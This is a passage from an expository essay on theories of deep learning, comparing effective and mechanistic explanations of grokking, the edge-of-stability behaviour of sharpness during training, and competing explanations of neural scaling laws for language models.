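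The theory has apparently had little follow-up so far. *Physical Review Letters* published it in 2025, and *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), which studies networks that predict numbers instead of classes, cites it. Shi and colleagues had reported similar load curves for such networks in their supplement. According to Morsch, the Basel group plans to apply the method to large language models and hopes that it will eventually replace some of the trial and error in training. He and Su's result for BERT suggests that this will not be straightforward. They suspect that the law fails for BERT because a language model learns features of individual tokens (words or pieces of words), while they had measured separation between whole sentences. Researchers will have to decide what a language model's layers are separating before they can draw a load curve for it.

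## Two explanations of the same experiment on delayed generalization

An effective theory like the chain of springs would be easier to judge if we had a mechanistic account of the same behaviour to compare it with. We can make that comparison for grokking, in which a small network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. Researchers published an effective theory of grokking in 2022 and a detailed account of its mechanism in 2023.

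### The original experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. Most of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 60 + 50 = 13 modulo 97. The transformers received each number as an abstract symbol, so they had to learn from the equations alone that 51 comes after 50.

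The best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The network trained on half of the equations and got nearly all of them right in under 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalizing before step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of the other half right. Someone who stopped training after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

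The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 per cent. Going from 30 to 25 per cent would therefore make generalization take between five and eight times as long. Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other changes they tried.

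### Numbers as particles

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, worked out their theory on a toy network that learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. The network gives each number a position, called its embedding, and adds the positions of the two inputs. A decoder then turns that sum into an answer. Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. If the positions of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and also answers 14, even if the network has never seen that example. Generalization therefore depends on how the network arranges the positions.

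Liu and colleagues treat the positions as particles that exert forces on one another. In one dimension, they move so as to reduce

effective loss = average of (xᵢ + xⱼ − xₘ − xₙ)² / sum of all x²

where the average runs over pairs of training examples, i + j and m + n, that have the same answer. The theory leaves out the decoder completely.

An example with the numbers 0 to 3 shows why there is a critical amount of data. If the training set contains 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, the forces stop when x₀ + x₃ = x₁ + x₂. The positions 0, 1, 2, 3 satisfy this equation, but so do 0, 1, 5, 6, which don't help with other sums. If the training set also contains 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, then x₀ + x₂ = 2x₁, and only evenly spaced positions satisfy both equations. If 2 + 2 is in the training set too, the network will get 1 + 3 right without having been trained on it.

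The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 possible pairs to add, and the theory predicts that a random training set will usually force even spacing once it contains about 40 per cent of them, or 22. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach a well-ordered arrangement changed sharply at about the same fraction. The match is impressive because the prediction comes from counting equations and has no constant to fit.

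The theory is less accurate about time. It predicts that the positions approach even spacing exponentially, at a rate that one can calculate from the training set and rises with the amount of data. Real networks also took fewer steps with more data, but the predicted and measured step counts agreed only qualitatively. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving out the decoder may account for the difference. They proved that an ideal network with zero training loss must satisfy the equations between positions, but they assumed the law by which the positions move.

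To find out when generalization is late, they varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay and sorted the results into four phases:

- In comprehension, training and test accuracy both pass 90 per cent within 100,000 steps, less than 1,000 steps apart.
- In grokking, both pass 90 per cent, but further apart.
- In memorization, only training accuracy does.
- In confusion, neither does.

In the phase diagram, grokking lay between comprehension and memorization. If the decoder learns much faster than the embeddings, it can fit the training examples before the embeddings' positions are in order. In a transformer that learned addition modulo 53, a high dropout rate made the model generalize in under 1,000 steps and removed the delay. The phase diagram is therefore useful for controlling grokking, but Liu and colleagues had to measure it. They could not have calculated it from their effective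 loss, which has no term for the decoder.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalized after about 10,000 passes through the data.

The network adds by rotating. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, and combines two numbers with the identity

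cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

and a similar one for the sine. It then scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between a + b and c. The cosine is highest when that angle is zero, which happens when c is correct.

One circle would not be enough, because its 113 numbers would be only 3.2 degrees apart. The cosine of 3.2 degrees is 0.998, so an answer wrong by one would score almost as well as the right answer, which scores 1. The network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 of these 3.2-degree steps apart. If the five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer wrong by one would score about −2. An answer wrong by 50 would score almost 1 on the last circle, but only about 0.1 in total.

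The weights and activity fit this description closely, but that doesn't show that the network depends on the circles, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. The network's last step uses ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent, which comes close to the step-by-step match that Ayonrinde and Jaburi demand.

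They then used the same removals to track training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, and it falls as the rotation method improves. The excluded loss is the training loss without the five frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them. These measures revealed three phases. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training data. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it built the rotation circuit, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Between 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

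### What the two accounts answer

| Question | Liu and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How much data is enough to generalize? | About 40 per cent in the toy task, calculated in advance | No predicted threshold, though the delay disappears with enough data |
| Which settings cause a delay? | A measured phase diagram | Their networks needed weight decay or another form of regularization |
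| How does the network compute the answer? | Only how it arranges the numbers | Rotation on five circles |
| What changes during the plateau? | The positions move towards order | The rotation circuit grows |
| At which step will test accuracy jump? | Only the trend with more data | No answer in advance |

The effective theory is better at prediction, since one can calculate the critical fraction before training. The restricted and excluded losses require the five frequencies, which researchers know only once training has finished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, says such measures are typically derived this way, and considers grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated the procedure most completely. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will come. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) adds that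 their three phases describe training at a high level but don't clearly explain the optimization that produces them.

The mechanistic account describes the plateau better. When Liu and colleagues plotted their transformer's embeddings, they saw no structure early on, then a circle just as the network generalized. They warned that such plots can miss structure. Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for, so their measures could detect a circuit thousands of passes before the jump.

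Neither account explains why the network memorizes before it generalizes. Liu and colleagues' phase diagram suggests that a fast-learning decoder is responsible, but they don't derive this from their theory, and a description of the finished rotation circuit can't show why the circuit took so long to form.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, combine features of both approaches. They assume that a network can contain two circuits that fit the training data, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Once the network gets every training answer right, it can still reduce its loss by raising the scores of the right answers, but weight decay penalizes large weights. Training therefore favours the more efficient circuit, which produces a given score with smaller weights. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient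 but slower to learn, the network first memorizes and then generalizes.

A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, whereas a generalizing circuit already gets new examples right. Suppose that, to reach a given score, the generalizing circuit always needs weights of total size 30, while the memorizing circuit needs 15 for 500 examples, 30 for 1,000 and 90 for 3,000. Weight decay favours the circuit that needs smaller weights, so it favours memorizing below 1,000 examples, the critical amount of data, and generalizing above it.

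Varma and colleagues derived new predictions from this explanation and tested them on addition modulo 113. The most surprising was ungrokking. They took a network that had generalized perfectly and kept training it on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a critical size, the network's test accuracy fell to nearly zero. As they had predicted, this critical size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because stronger weight decay doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

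They also looked for semi-grokking, a late rise to only middling test accuracy, which could happen if the two circuits were equally efficient. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it, and one reached 83 per cent accuracy. This is weaker support for the theory, which allowed semi-grokking but didn't strictly imply it.

Ungrokking also helps distinguish this theory from Liu and colleagues', which predicts a critical amount of data for a different reason. In the particle picture, evenly spaced positions satisfy the equations from any training set, so removing examples creates no force to disturb them. The effective loss alone therefore doesn't explain why a network would lose an arrangement it has already found. Varma and colleagues' theory explains this because a network can memorize a small enough dataset with a smaller weight norm than it needs to generalize.

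Circuit efficiency is an effective theory in the sense used here, since its main quantities are the size of the weights and the amount of data. Like Levy's gates, its circuits could work in many different ways without affecting the argument. But Varma and colleagues needed to know the mechanism to test the theory. To measure the generalizing circuit alone, they chose networks in which more than 95 per cent of the output came from the trigonometric part that Nanda and colleagues had identified.

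The theory's main weakness is that it relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' best-known run used none. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits to some extent, which would also explain why grokking takes longer with less weight decay. They leave open why generalizing circuits develop more slowly and why the delay grows so fast as the training set shrinks.

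### The same task, different algorithms

Some networks that add perfectly use a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues found. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how much the networks used attention, the operation that sets how much weight each input gets. They found that networks with full attention used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. Networks with constant attention, which gives every input the same weight, used another method, the Pizza.

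A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs and checks which slice of the circle it falls in. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4, so both pairs give the answer 4. This requires only absolute values, which the neurons can compute easily, whereas the Clock requires multiplication. The method works poorly for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always at the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The network uses several circles to get around this.

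Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference by comparing formulas for the two methods with a network's outputs. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the researchers increased attention, and wider networks switched at a higher level of attention. Many networks used neither method. Among transformers with perfect test accuracy, only 34 per cent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers placed the numbers on circles.

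Nanda and colleagues' account explains how their network adds, but we can't assume it explains how another network adds. Test accuracy is perfect whichever method a network uses, so we can't use it to identify the method. A theory of when networks generalize might cover all these networks, since it doesn't have to specify the method.

The methods may be more alike than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both Clock and Pizza networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows down the answer to numbers at roughly regular intervals, and only one number fits all the groups. This resembles the mechanist's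 reply to Batterman and Rice, that different mechanisms can be the same when described coarsely enough. But the similarity between Clocks and Pizzas doesn't show that networks without circles work this way too.

### Where the explanation stands

By 2026 researchers had several partly successful explanations of grokking but did not agree on one. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed a theory with one main variable, the overall size of the weights. The training loss can be low at any large size, but the test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with oversized weights can therefore fit its data at once and generalize only after its weights have shrunk. Using this theory, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Weight size is therefore sometimes more than an indicator, since changing it at the start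 can change the outcome. Another account attributes the delay to a late change from lazy to rich training.

Research has since concentrated on the delay itself. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a law for the delay. According to the paper, earlier studies established what grokking looks like and which circuits emerge, but not why it takes so long. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) examines whether measured speeds of memorizing and generalizing can predict the network size at which grokking begins. Engineers can already shorten the delay without a settled explanation for it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites work that made grokking more than 50 times faster by amplifying the slowly varying part of the gradient.

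Grokking may have no single explanation. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same delay in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. Neither method has circuits of neurons, so competition between such circuits can't be necessary for grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that can grok without weight decay, and warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. If so, the shared curve is weak evidence of universality in the physicist's sense. Magnets and fluids share an exponent because the same argument applies to both, and nobody has given such an argument for everything people call grokking.

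### Whether grokking is worth explaining

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, object that people who train real models seldom encounter grokking. It occurs mostly on small arithmetic datasets and weakens as the datasets grow. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data, but generally by using much larger initial weights than usual. Part of its apparent suddenness also comes from plotting accuracy, since the loss often changes less abruptly. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that explaining only grokking may be worth no more than solving a puzzle.

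They give a joking example of what they call a narrow ad hoc hypothesis. If we round a network's weights and count the primes among them, the count closely tracks test performance in their example of grokking. One could invent a story about why training produces primes, but an engineer could not improve test performance by controlling how many there are.

The joke theory of primes is narrow, but its worse fault is that the number of primes presumably tracks test accuracy without affecting it. If the number changed while the network's outputs stayed almost the same, the accuracy presumably would not change. Nanda and colleagues' account is also narrow, since it concerns one small network, but it passed tests that the theory of primes would fail. Still, a correct explanation can be of little use, and Jeffares and van der Schaar are mainly concerned with usefulness.

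Jeffares and van der Schaar still think small, strange cases like these are valuable for testing general theories, because they are easy to reproduce and can expose mistakes in what people believe about ordinary training. Researchers studying grokking have already found that a network can make steady progress internally while its test curve stays flat. They also found numerical instabilities in softmax, a standard function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and developed a more stable alternative. Bohr similarly tested a theory of the atom on a small, simple case, the spectral lines of hydrogen.

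By this standard, the circuit-efficiency theory seems the most promising of the three accounts, because weight decay is common and, according to the theory, should favour more efficient circuits. Varma and colleagues don't expect language models to show the same sudden jump, since these models contain many circuits that differ widely in speed and efficiency. Some transformers, however, learn to pick up patterns from their input and later lose this ability, relying instead on what they have stored in their weights. With weight decay, the ability remains strong. Varma and colleagues think weight decay is again preserving the more efficient circuit, and researchers could test this by measuring the efficiency of both circuits as the amount of data changes.

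## Laws measured across many training runs

People who train large models seldom see grokking, but two other regularities appear in many of the networks researchers have measured. The first describes how the curvature of the loss changes during training, and theorists explained much of it within a few years of its discovery. The second relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Companies have used it since 2020 to plan very expensive training runs, although nobody has established why it holds.

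### Sharpness and the learning rate

A network's loss depends on all of its weights, and it curves more in some directions than in others. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. It equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. With only one weight, sharpness is the second derivative.

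To see why sharpness limits the learning rate η, take a valley in which the loss is ½ax², where x is the distance from the bottom and a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

new x = (1 − ηa) × old x

With a learning rate of 0.02 and a curvature of 90, each step multiplies x by −0.8. The weight jumps across the bottom every time but lands closer to it, and after ten steps it is at about a tenth of its original distance. With a curvature of 110, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and after ten steps the weight is about six times as far away as it started. The boundary between these two behaviors is a multiplier of −1, which occurs at a = 2/η, or 100 here. The one-weight network from earlier has a curvature of 8, so its highest stable learning rate is 2/8 = 0.25, the value above which θ never settled.

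The classical advice is therefore to choose a learning rate η low enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η. In one experiment in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step to avoid sampling noise. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness kept rising, which they called progressive sharpening. With η at 0.01, it reached the threshold of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, and the loss jumped about 215 steps later.

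In a valley of fixed shape, the weights would have kept swinging more and more widely. In the network, the sharpness instead stopped rising and stayed at or just above 200, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell in the long run. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found it in a wide range of architectures and tasks.

They also intervened by cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped when it reached the new threshold of 300. They also tested momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. If that fraction is nine tenths and η is 0.01, the calculation for a fixed valley gives a threshold of 380 instead of 200. With several amounts of momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the calculated threshold.

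### Why the weights do not fly apart

By 2021, researchers knew the sharpness at which training should become unstable, but not why the instability stopped. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found that the swings themselves reduce the sharpness. The process resembles descending a valley whose walls become gentler in one direction along the floor. From partway up either wall, the steepest way down leads mostly across the valley but also slightly towards the gentler part. The movements across the valley alternate in direction and largely cancel, while the small movements towards the gentler part add up.

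A loss with two variables shows how this works:

loss = ½sx² − 50s

As before, x is the distance from the valley floor and s is very nearly the sharpness, but now training can change s too. With η at 0.02, each step changes s by 1 − 0.01x². When the weights are on the floor (x = 0), s rises by 1 per step, which is progressive sharpening. Once s passes 100, the swings in x grow. When they reach 10, s stops rising, and when they reach 20, s falls by 3 per step. Soon s drops below 100, the swings shrink, and the cycle starts again. Classical analyses miss this cycle because they approximate the loss by a quadratic, whose curvature is constant.

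For networks in general, Damian and colleagues derived the approximate equations

new x = −(1 + ηy) × old x

new y = old y + η(α − βx²/2)

where y is the sharpness minus 2/η, α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the swings lower it. With a change of variables these become the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, in which prey increase until the predators they feed have multiplied enough to reduce them. Damian and colleagues proved that, under conditions they checked on standard networks, real training stays close to what an extended version of these equations predicts.

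The equations cover only one unstable direction, and in practice several directions often reach the threshold together and affect one another chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, avoided this difficulty by averaging over the swings. For a single unstable direction, the averaged weights follow

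rate of change = −η × (gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness)

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. They did not work out σ² by following the swings. They required the sharpness to stay at 2/η, as experiments show it does, and only one value of σ² achieves this. In the example above that value is 100, because swings of size 10 exactly cancel the rise in s.

This is a derived theory with one phenomenological assumption. The assumption doesn't guarantee that the theory's other predictions will be right, but many of them were. The calculated σ² matched the measured size of the swings, and the equations predicted the smoothed loss curves of six architectures, including a transformer. The weights stayed much closer to the predicted path than to the path calculated without the swings.

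Their success also suggests that the exact pattern of the swings doesn't matter to the long-run path once we know their average size. This is conditional irrelevance in Woodward's sense, here with numerical evidence. The theory also identifies causes. In the classical picture, training converges because the sharpness is already low, but Cohen and colleagues point out that a feedback loop keeps it low. They also used the equations to remove one effect and keep the rest for RMSProp, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Without the term that lowers the curvature, the weights moved into sharper regions, where the steps were smaller and the loss fell more slowly. Nobody could do this experiment on the network itself, because real swings always affect the curvature.

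The theory does all this without describing individual neurons, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge its limits. It treats the loss as a black box, so it can't show what each layer contributes to the sharpness or how lower sharpness changes what the network learns. It becomes less accurate at high learning rates and may fail for networks that use ReLU. The calculations also require so much computation that they could test it only on small networks.

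### What remains unexplained about sharpness

These accounts explain why the sharpness stops at 2/η, but not why it rises. Damian and colleagues assumed that α was positive, and the later equations work whether or not the sharpness tends to rise. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier in extremely small steps in 2021, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Sharpness rises less in wider networks, and the kernel theory implies that it doesn't rise at infinite width, because the curvature stays constant during training.

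Experiments by Lee and Lee (2026) in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* suggest that the cause of progressive sharpening lies in the network and its task rather than the optimizer. They trained three small architectures on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into changes in the weights. After they rescaled the learning rate to account for each optimizer's overall strength, the sharpness curves almost coincided across optimizers until training neared the edge of stability. The shape of the curve differed between architectures.

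Lee and Lee also report that the sharpness doesn't always rise, since at low learning rates it ended below its initial value. But those runs barely reduced the loss in 200,000 steps, so they may have ended during the early dip in sharpness that Cohen and colleagues also saw.

Mathematicians have proved that progressive sharpening occurs in some simple cases, including, according to Simon and colleagues, deep networks without thresholds. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves it for a tiny classifier with particular starting weights and learning rates. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of progressive sharpening in realistic networks.

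Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, objects that earlier accounts don't explain why training should reach 2/η from an arbitrary starting point. He derives an exact relation:

sum over all steps of [squared step length × (2/η − curvature along the step)] = 2 × total fall in the loss

The loss can fall only so far, so if the squared step lengths add up without limit, the average curvature, weighted by those squared lengths, has to approach 2/η. In the valley with a curvature of 90 and a learning rate of 0.02, the steps shrink so quickly that the sum is finite, and the curvature stays at 90 instead of approaching 100, even though Litman's relation holds there too. We would still need to know why real networks keep taking large enough steps, which seems to bring back the question of progressive sharpening.

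Practical training also uses small batches, and the sharpness then settles below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended the feedback equations to this case. Random gradients keep the weights swinging even when the valley is gentle enough for the swings to die out, so the swings and the rise in sharpness balance at a lower value:

sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβv/4α

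where v is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. The noise variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so if the shortfall is 20 at one batch size, it should be about 10 at twice that size, other things being equal. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with measurements on three types of network trained on CIFAR-10. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns that sharpness measured on the full dataset can mislead when training uses small batches. An alternative is batch sharpness, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, which does level off at 2/η.

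### A power law for the loss

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes to predict the next token in a text. When they had plenty of data and trained for long enough, the test loss followed

loss = (constant/N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode tokens and their positions. This is a power law, and it makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, so the loss falls by about 16 per cent. Halving it would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The OpenAI group found similar laws for the amount of data and the amount of computation, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as how deep it was for its width, mattered little by comparison.

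A pure power law can't hold forever, because no model can predict every word that people will write. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor:

loss = 1.69 + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. The exponent depends partly on the choice of formula. The 0.34 here is much larger than 0.076, but it applies only to the part of the loss above the floor. With unlimited data, going from one billion to ten billion parameters cuts that part by 54 per cent but the whole loss by only 9 per cent, from about 2.04 to 1.85.

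### Two studies that gave different advice

Both groups used their fits to advise on how to spend a fixed amount of computation. A larger model needs more computation per token, so it can train on fewer tokens. According to the OpenAI study, most of any extra computation should go into a larger model, whose size should grow as computation to the power 0.73. The DeepMind study recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion, so that each grows as the square root of computation. For a company with 1,000 times as much computation, the advice differs greatly:

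| Study | Increase in model size | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | about 155 times | about 6.5 times |
| DeepMind, 2022 | about 32 times | about 32 times |

The DeepMind group tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training the group's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly all the tasks the group tried. The largest model used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so the test was an extrapolation as well as an intervention on the balance between model size and data.

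The DeepMind group suspected that the OpenAI group had gone wrong by not matching the schedule on which the learning rate falls to the length of each run. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the OpenAI result and then corrected the procedure step by step until they got the DeepMind result. The schedule turned out not to be essential. They found three other causes:

- The OpenAI group had left the network's last layer out of its count of computation, although this layer takes a large share of the work in a small model.
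- The learning rate rose gradually over a fixed number of steps at the start, which used up too much of the short runs that suit small models.
- The best optimizer settings change with model size, and the OpenAI group had not adjusted them.

Also in 2024, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attributed much of the disagreement to the OpenAI group's decision to leave the embedding table out of its parameter counts. This table gives each token its initial list of numbers. In a transformer with 8 layers, a width of 512 and 50,000 possible tokens, the table has about 26 million parameters and the layers have about 25 million. In one with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the table has about 0.6 billion and the layers have about 174 billion. Leaving out the table halves the small model's parameter count but hardly changes the large model's. When Pearce and Song counted parameters this way in small models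 that followed DeepMind's formula, they got an exponent close to OpenAI's.

The two 2024 studies stress different details but describe the same kind of mistake. The OpenAI law fitted its own data very well, but it summarized what happened when one group enlarged its models in one particular way. As the models grew, the quality of the settings and the share of uncounted work also changed, just as training time increased with network size in the imagined laboratory. Because these hidden factors changed smoothly with size, a good fit over many orders of magnitude couldn't reveal the mistake.

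The DeepMind fit needed correcting as well. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from one of the published graphs and fitted the formula again. They got exponents of about 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, instead of 0.34 and 0.28. The DeepMind group's published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the group had probably done fewer than 500. The new exponents give stronger support than the original ones to the advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion.

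### Four explanations for the same curve

Simon and colleagues write that we still don't know why the loss follows a power law or what sets its exponent. Most proposed explanations rely on the structure of the data.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan suggested in 2020 that how fast the loss falls as a network grows depends on the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. In their account, a network with N parameters in effect divides the inputs into about N regions and fits a simple function in each. If a square is divided into 100 equal smaller squares, each is a tenth as wide as the original, and with 10,000 each is a hundredth as wide. In d dimensions, the width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the network fits a sloping plane in each region, the squared error shrinks as the fourth power of the width, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of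 0.076 would then mean that text has about 53 dimensions.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn discrete skills, starting with the most common. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and each missing skill adds the same amount of loss whenever it is needed. A network with the first 10 skills then has a loss proportional to 1/11² + 1/12² + …, which is about 0.095. With the first 100 skills, the sum is about 0.01. Learning ten times as many skills therefore reduces the loss by nearly a factor of ten. If skill frequency declined at a different rate, the power law relating loss to the number of skills would have a different exponent. The total loss can fall smoothly even if the network acquires each skill suddenly.

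A third explanation relies on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference between features. Yizhou Liu and two co-authors argued in 2025 that this makes the loss above the floor inversely proportional to the width, for many different distributions of features. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so the exponent relating loss to parameter count is about 1/3.

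In the fourth explanation, the power law comes from the spectrum of the data, meaning how much the inputs vary along each of their main directions. Zhang, in *Neural Networks, Scaling Laws and Effective Field Theories*, describes a model that Maloney, Roberts and Sully introduced and partly solved. In this model, the variation along the k-th direction is proportional to k^−(1+α), and the network adjusts only its output weights while its features stay random. With N features, the network can capture roughly the N strongest directions. The variation it misses is proportional to the sum of k^−(1+α) over the weaker directions, which falls roughly as N^−α. Natural images and text have spectra of roughly this form. Zhang concludes that scaling laws don't seem to depend, at least to a first approximation, on a network's ability to learn features.

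These explanations differ on what happens inside a network. In one, the network acquires skills one after another, while in another its features never change. But the accounts based on skills and on spectra use the same sum, so they give the same curve. Three of the four also contain a number that was not fixed in advance. To match an exponent of 0.076, one can set the dimension to 53, or let skills or directions decline as k^−1.076. A straight line on a logarithmic graph gives only a slope to match, and each of these three theories can produce any slope. The superposition theory is easier to refute, because it predicts an exponent of about 1/3 whatever the data. That agrees with the 0.34 that DeepMind found using a formula with a floor, but not with OpenAI's 0.076.

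We can distinguish the theories better by what else they predict. Zhang's model predicts that the loss stays the same if we swap the number of features and the number of training examples, so the exponents for size and data should be equal. The skills theory predicts different exponents, because rare skills need a lot of data. If the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k² and the network needs a certain number of examples of each skill, then 100 times the data teaches it only ten times as many skills. More generally, if the exponent for size is α, the exponent for data should be α/(1 + α). With 0.34 for size this gives 0.25, which is close to the 0.28 in DeepMind's original fit. In the corrected fit to the same data, however, the exponents are 0.35 and 0.37, which are nearly equal, as Zhang's model predicts. Neither fit is a clean test, since Zhang's model uses the number of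 features and the fits use the number of parameters.

Another approach is to measure the adjustable number independently. Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks, which let them vary the dimension, and the exponents changed roughly as predicted. Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the frequencies of the skills fell off at about the right rate. An even better test would be to change the data, for instance by making rare skills more common, and check whether the exponent changes by the predicted amount.

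Batterman and Rice might suggest that the explanations can be compatible. If any source of loss with a long enough tail of small contributions gives a power law, this shared feature may explain the shape of the curve, whether the contributions are skills or directions in the data. But it wouldn't explain the exponent, which is the number engineers need. Simon and colleagues say the exponent may also depend on the architecture and the optimizer. If so, no theory about data alone could predict it.

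### Predicting the exponent in advance

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, claim to have the first theory that predicts the scaling exponent for language models trained on real text. The theory covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance. Before training, they measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, and how quickly the uncertainty about the next token falls as the model receives more of the preceding text. Their formula gives the exponent from these two measurements, with no adjustable constants.

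A simplified argument shows how two such measurements could be enough. Random error in an estimated correlation shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of data, so 16 times the data cuts the error to a quarter. If correlations weaken in proportion to distance, the model can then detect them four times as far back. If the avoidable uncertainty falls as one over the square root of the length of text the model can use, that uncertainty halves. The loss above the floor therefore halves with every 16-fold increase in data, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.25.

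Cagnetta and colleagues report that the predicted exponents closely match those they measured when they trained two kinds of transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text. This is stronger evidence than a fitted curve, because the slope was predicted from measurements on the text and could have been wrong. In this respect it resembles Bohr's calculation of the constant in Balmer's formula. But two collections of text are a small sample, and the theory doesn't cover the effect of model size. Simon and colleagues cite this work as progress but say that no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings.

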